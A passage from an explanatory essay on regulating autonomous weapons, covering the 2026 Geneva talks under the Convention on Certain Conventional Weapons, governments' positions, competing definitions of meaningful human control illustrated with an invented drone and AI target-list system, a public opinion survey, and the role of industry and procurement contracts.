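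Some defenders of the claim that algorithms can make war more humane have no products to sell. Arkin made it as a university researcher, though with Army funding. Heller says he would gladly join the campaign against autonomous weapons if they turned out to be unable to obey the law better than soldiers. The US commission on AI chaired by Eric Schmidt, which was less independent of the industry, also wrote that well-designed and well-tested autonomous weapons could improve compliance with the law. On the other side, Schwarz and Renic belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which supports limits on such weapons, so their arguments need checking too.

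Heller and his critics agree that states should do the checking. International law obliges states to review new weapons, and Heller says they must not hand that duty to companies. A ministry could test the product on its own cases, including some designed to deceive it, and compare the product's errors with those of its staff. It should also record how many attacks its units carry out before and after they receive the product, because a seller can supply the error rate but only the armed force knows whether it has begun to attack more often.

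## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons and human control

International law leaves each state to review its own new weapons, so one state can approve a weapon that another rejects. Governments have discussed common rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade. At a conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, they agreed to spend two more years working on an international instrument, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

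### The convention and its consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons that have indiscriminate effects or cause excessive suffering. The rules for particular weapons are in its protocols. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) lists mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers among the weapons they cover. Supporters of new rules want another protocol for autonomous weapons. International humanitarian law already applies to these weapons, so the disagreement is about whether they also need rules of their own.

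The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report. If 127 states wanted to ban drones that hunt people and one would accept only better operator training, the conference could adopt the training or nothing. A state content with the existing law has the best bargaining position because it loses nothing if the talks fail.

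Something similar happened at the previous review conference, in December 2021. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) holds Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for stopping a majority from opening negotiations. The parties settled for ten days of further discussion in 2022. At that time 40 countries had called for new law. By November 2026 about 100 wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to a Reuters report relayed by Khaama Press, but because decisions required consensus, a few opponents could still block them.

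States that want a treaty can also negotiate one outside the Geneva talks, as they did for antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions. The United States and Russia joined neither of those treaties. South Korea and Japan want the work to stay in Geneva because the major military powers take part there. South Africa also wants it to stay there, although it favours a treaty. Supporters of a separate treaty hope that it would stigmatise the weapons even among states that never sign. India evidently takes that possibility seriously, since it has asked the other parties not to stigmatise emerging technologies. But stigma is less likely to make states give up a weapon that gives their armies a large advantage than to make them give up landmines.

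### The November conference

On the first morning, Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, join the debate. This blocked the agenda, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*, and delegates spent much of the week in informal closed-door meetings. HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus* reports that they had to leave the main hall on Friday because technicians were preparing it for the chess world championship. A draft from that stage would have launched negotiations on a "framework protocol" setting out how existing law applies to autonomous weapons and perhaps adding new rules.

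The final text asks a group of government experts to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 and to recommend whether it should be binding. The conference president, Julien Thöni, said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that some delegations had refused the word "negotiate". A mandate to negotiate would have pointed towards a treaty, whereas a mandate to elaborate an instrument can lead to either a treaty or a declaration that no state is obliged to follow. The group will again work by consensus, so any state can still block a treaty.

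Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, Anews reports. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". In 2021, the parties agreed only to consider proposals. The experts now have a starting text and a deadline, but no guarantee that the most heavily armed states will accept any limit they don't already observe.

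Diplomats blamed Russia most, saying it had deliberately obstructed the talks while the Americans looked for a compromise, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which summarises a Guardian report. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries were behind Russia. His suspicion is hard to prove, but under consensus rules, once one state has objected, others that dislike the proposal can keep quiet and still see it blocked.

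### What the governments want, and why

In October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among the abstainers. The committee decides by majority, so five votes could not block it, but the resolution does not oblige any state to negotiate.

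Support for a strong treaty is also weaker than the vote suggests. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted just over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. A government can easily vote for a resolution and then argue for weak rules or a long timetable.

Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating a binding instrument. At a preparatory meeting in September, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria argued that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way, and that more discussion without a clear aim would settle nothing. Panama doubted that repeating ten years of talks was worth the money, and said the experts should meet for no more than five days if the mandate stayed much the same.

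The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users can't predict, ban those designed or used to attack people, and restrict the rest. Its main reason is that users who don't know what a weapon will strike, or when and where, will find it hard to protect civilians as the law requires.

Russia said in September that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. In its view, existing law is enough, autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war, and each state should decide how to exercise human control. An international standard that accepted this last point would require little, because a state could meet it by doing whatever it already does. In earlier rounds of the talks, Israel likewise argued that existing law was adequate and that these weapons could have humanitarian advantages.

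The United States asked for several years, more sessions and specialist subgroups, saying the experts still had to work out how existing law applies and when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. It proposed five years of talks, while the Red Cross wanted one, according to HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. France, which was open to negotiations, listed some of the same unsolved problems, so they are probably real. However, a government might also ask for five years because it wanted to finish its weapons before any rules arrived.

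China's position is hard to classify. The Guardian's report counted China among the states that supported or were open to a protocol, although it had abstained in October. In 2021 it favoured a ban on use only, which would leave a country free to develop and export the weapons.

### What the experts agreed in September

The expert group met for ten days a year from 2024 to 2026 under a Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch. On 4 September 2026 it adopted a set of "elements" for a future instrument. These describe the weapons they cover, restate the relevant law, and list measures to reduce risk and keep people accountable.

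Earlier drafts called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Delegates described the adopted version as saying that "control and human judgment" are necessary to comply with the law. Italy said that people could exercise them directly or indirectly. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair had earlier asked whether indirect control could mean control exercised before the weapon selects a target. If so, an officer who sets a drone's search area and then stops supervising it has arguably exercised control. Turkey stated for the record that it did not read the text as requiring constant direct control.

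American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. UN staff had switched off the cameras and observers had left. Each delegation had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number in many others. The US and Russia removed requirements that the weapons be "predictable" and "reliable", that users consider ethics, and that people review military targets identified by AI before an attack. The final report also dropped references to explainability and traceability, which help investigators find out why a system chose a target and who was responsible. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, but it joined the consensus, as did every other state that wanted stronger safeguards.

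The deletions seem odd given American policy. According to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a Xinhua report on the same investigation (Tan, 2026), the Pentagon's 2023 directive contains provisions similar to several that American diplomats removed. NDTV reports that the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines. A government may be willing to follow a rule as its own policy, which it can change, but not to accept it as an obligation to other countries.

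The United States may also be about to change its directive on autonomous weapons. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, but the Pentagon had not released the new version by late September. American diplomats were therefore negotiating over human control while their government was rewriting its policy on the subject.

### What human control might mean

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group that began using it in 2013. The group wanted people to have such control over each attack. In later papers it said this would require predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information about the target and its surroundings, a chance to intervene in time, and someone who is accountable. The Americans and Russians struck out "predictable" and "reliable", among other words, in September.

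The American directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Judgement differs from control, because a commander can think carefully before launching a weapon and have no power over it afterwards. The word "appropriate" lets the required level vary with the situation, with good reason. When a dozen missiles are approaching a ship, nobody has time to approve each interception, and a rule that required approval would get the crew killed. But the phrase sets no minimum, so it is hard to show that a commander has exercised too little judgement.

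To keep careful judgement in fast operations, Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, suggests that commanders write an "advance control directive", much as patients can record which treatments they would accept if they became unable to decide. Commanders would write the directive after working with a system in exercises and slowed-down simulations, and it would state what the system may do and who answers for it. This is more demanding than ordering a machine to attack anything that looks like a tank, because the commander has to have seen how the machine behaves. As with the medical version, people can't write instructions for events they haven't imagined.

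The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered the most developed account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from theories of moral responsibility, in which a person controls an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and is that person's own. For machines they turned this into two conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. If a fact appears that would give them a reason to stop, the system stops.
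- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for the outcome.

A machine acting alone could meet both conditions, while a system could fail both even if a person approves every strike. This makes the account useful for decision-support software, which most official definitions leave out. Its drawback is that both conditions are matters of degree. An inspector can more easily check whether a weapon has an abort switch than whether it responds to enough of its users' reasons.

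### A drone and a list of targets

Two invented systems show how much depends on the choice of standard.

The first is an attack drone. Its pilot finds a truck-mounted rocket launcher and marks it on the screen, and jamming then cuts the link 25 seconds before impact. The basic model steers to the marked truck and crashes into open ground if it loses sight of the truck. If the advanced model loses sight of the truck, it searches the surrounding square kilometre and attacks the next vehicle that looks like a launcher.

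The second is a program in a headquarters that proposes 500 targets a day to one officer, each with a picture, a score and coordinates. The officer approves or rejects them in an eight-hour shift, which allows 58 seconds for each. Artillery crews fire at whatever the officer approves.

Suppose an officer reviews 500 proposed strikes a day and 96% of them are correct. The other 20 are mistakes, and if the officer catches half of them, ten approved strikes a day will hit the wrong place. A drone that attacked the wrong vehicle on one flight in ten would have to make 100 flights a day to make as many mistakes, but most of the rules under discussion in Geneva apply only to the drone.

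According to the chair's explanation of the experts' text, recorded in a United Nations transcript, the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. As under the American directive, a weapon that attacks only a "specific group of targets" chosen by people does not count as autonomous. But a system is covered if people give it only a category and it identifies which objects belong there. The basic drone is therefore probably outside the definition, because a pilot chose the truck. The advanced drone is inside it, even if it has never used its search function.

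The American directive classifies a weapon by what it is intended to do. A manufacturer could avoid the review by senior officials by arguing that the advanced drone is semi-autonomous as long as users mean it to attack only marked targets. The original 2012 version addressed this case by requiring that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms not select new targets after losing contact.

| Standard | Basic drone | Advanced drone | Target list |
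|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law on conduct in war | Applies | Applies | Applies to each strike |
| Senior review under the US directive | Not required | Usually required, if intended to choose targets | Not required |
| Experts' description of September 2026 | Probably outside | Covered | Outside |
| Red Cross's proposed bans | Probably outside | Probably covered, as unpredictable | Outside |
| Article 36's control over individual attacks | Applies | Applies | Applies to each strike |
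| Tracking and tracing | Applies | Applies | Applies |

The third and fourth rows do not cover the list of targets, because a program that sends suggestions to an officer does not attack anything. The wording could leave another gap. Reaching Critical Will reports that in January 2026 the chair put "identify" back beside "select and engage" in the draft, and added a paragraph to answer worries that the change would narrow the definition. If a weapon must do all three to count as autonomous, a company could put identification in a separate program and argue that the weapon merely receives a list.

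Existing law applies to the officer, who must do everything feasible to verify each target, but it sets no minimum time for doing so and no maximum number of proposals. The deleted requirement that people review targets identified by AI came closest to addressing the problem. However, it was part of a text about autonomous weapons, so it might not have applied to a headquarters program. Even if it had, the officer with 58 seconds could have claimed to satisfy it.

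The tracking and tracing conditions give a more useful comparison. The pilot would call off the attack if a child ran up to the truck, but the basic drone can't respond to that reason in the last 25 seconds, so it fails the tracking condition during that time. It can meet the tracing condition, because the pilot chose the truck and can understand what the drone will do after it loses contact. The advanced drone does worse on both conditions, since the pilot may never have seen the vehicle it hits.

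The target list could fail both conditions. If the program scores a house without data on who lives next door, its proposals don't respond to a fact that the commander would care about. The officer who knows about the individual strike may not know how the program produced the score, and the engineers who understand the program have never heard of the house. Unless training and good records give one person both kinds of knowledge, nobody meets the tracing condition, even though the officer signs every approval.

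One reason to leave such software out of a treaty on weapons is that armies use programs for maps, weather and fuel as well as for targets, and a treaty covering everything that informs a decision would be unworkable. Another is that inspectors would find it hard to see how a foreign headquarters works. But states could write a narrower rule for programs that propose people or objects to attack, for example by requiring enough reviewers to give each proposal proper attention. At 20 minutes each, 500 proposals would occupy 21 officers for an eight-hour shift.

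### What the public accepts

Judging by one large survey, there is little public pressure to close this gap. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries on six military uses of AI in January 2026: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated each use from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate").

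The three non-lethal uses were finding supply routes in satellite images, recommending safe evacuation routes, and steering drones that disrupt enemy communications. The lethal uses were identifying targets for future air strikes, suggesting ways to attack during combat, and running a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

People in every country preferred the non-lethal uses and liked the fully autonomous lethal system least. But its average rating fell below the midpoint of the scale only in Britain, at 3.89. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4.) The item described a defensive system, and an offensive one would probably have scored lower.

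People who rated the general benefits of AI one point higher tended to rate its military uses 0.45 points higher, after allowing for other differences. Greater willingness to use military force was associated with 0.17 points more support. Moral opposition to letting machines kill made almost no difference to the overall rating, but was associated with lower support for the autonomous lethal system.

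People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more favourable to its military use. The researchers had not expected this, and suggest that some respondents may fear what other countries will do with AI. If so, warnings about dangerous AI could increase support for buying it, although a one-time survey can't test this.

The results fit the attention diplomats have given to autonomous weapons, but they don't show that people would accept the invented target list. When Ipsos asked about air strikes, it did not tell respondents how many targets the AI would propose or how long anyone would look at them. Ipsos also finished the survey before the war with Iran and the strike on the school in Minab, and did not include Russia, Israel, India, Turkey or Ukraine.

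### How commercial interests bear on the rules

Governments have openly raised industry's interests in the talks. In September, Turkey said nothing in the report should limit "legitimate research, development and industrial activities" or oblige anyone to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. India said a future framework should not hold back legitimate research or the peaceful use of new technology.

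The argument about innovation is partly right. Software that helps a drone follow a truck can also help a farm robot follow a row of crops, so a ban on the underlying technology would hurt companies that have nothing to do with war. But the experts were discussing narrower rules. Their December 2025 draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, would bar states from manufacturing, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that can't be used lawfully, except for the small numbers they need for training and countermeasures. Companies would not lose any legitimate customers under such a rule.

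Secrecy creates a more serious conflict. A supplier has good commercial reasons to keep its code and data secret, and an army may fear that an enemy would exploit them. But investigators may need that code and data to learn why a weapon hit a clinic. States could let a small group of inspectors with security clearance examine them after a suspected violation, which would protect most trade secrets.

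By the last week of the experts' talks, the chair had dropped a paragraph covering manufacture. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that he attributed this to a problem with wording rather than to the influence of arms companies. Some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounds like treaty language, and the weaker "should" risked diluting duties that states already have. He left the matter for possible later negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the decision, and Armenia regretted that the text did not deal with transfers.

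When the chair later thanked contributors, he named governments, the UN, the Red Cross, other international organisations, civil society and academia, but not companies. Companies may still have advised governments at home, where most lobbying takes place, but none of the public accounts of the talks describes a company drafting a provision or requesting a deletion. A company's written proposal that reappears in a government's amendment would be better evidence of company influence.

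Commercial influence alone doesn't explain governments' positions. Russia, where the state controls most of the arms industry, obstructed the talks more than the United States, which has the largest venture-backed arms companies. Both have a military reason to avoid restrictions. Turkey exports drones and uses them in its own operations, so its statement could protect its sales, its own use of drones, or both. Commercial interests probably explain the wording about source code better than they explain the refusal to accept a treaty.

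Companies also benefit from military exemptions in civilian AI law. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever carries out the work. A program used only to rank people for air strikes is therefore exempt from the requirements on data quality, records and human oversight that the Act sets for high-risk systems, such as programs that rank job applicants. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI also excludes national defence.

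The EU had legal reasons for exempting military AI from the AI Act. Defence is mainly a matter for member states, and the Act's preamble calls public international law the more suitable framework for AI used in lethal force. This reasoning is less reassuring because states have not yet agreed on international rules for this use, and a single government can block them. Companies had an interest in the exemption, but governments that wanted to keep control over defence had enough reason to demand it without corporate pressure.

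### Contracts as a substitute

A defence ministry can set the terms of its own contracts without the agreement of 127 other governments. It can refuse to pay for a targeting program unless the supplier discloses error rates, keeps logs that investigators can read and limits how many proposals reach one officer. A limit of 40 in an eight-hour shift would leave the officer 12 minutes for each. Such terms could cover the target list as easily as the drone. They could also restore, for that ministry, the explainability and traceability that the experts dropped.

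Suppliers can also set terms, as Anthropic did, but the Pentagon could buy from others on looser terms. Terms set by the buyer are less vulnerable to this because a supplier has to accept them to make the sale.

But contracts are a poor replacement for a treaty. They bind only the two parties, and an army has little reason to limit its speed if it expects the enemy to accept no limit. Much of the content of these contracts is secret. A ministry can also waive a limit it wrote, and is most likely to do so during a war, when commanders want more targets and the officer reviewing them has the least time.
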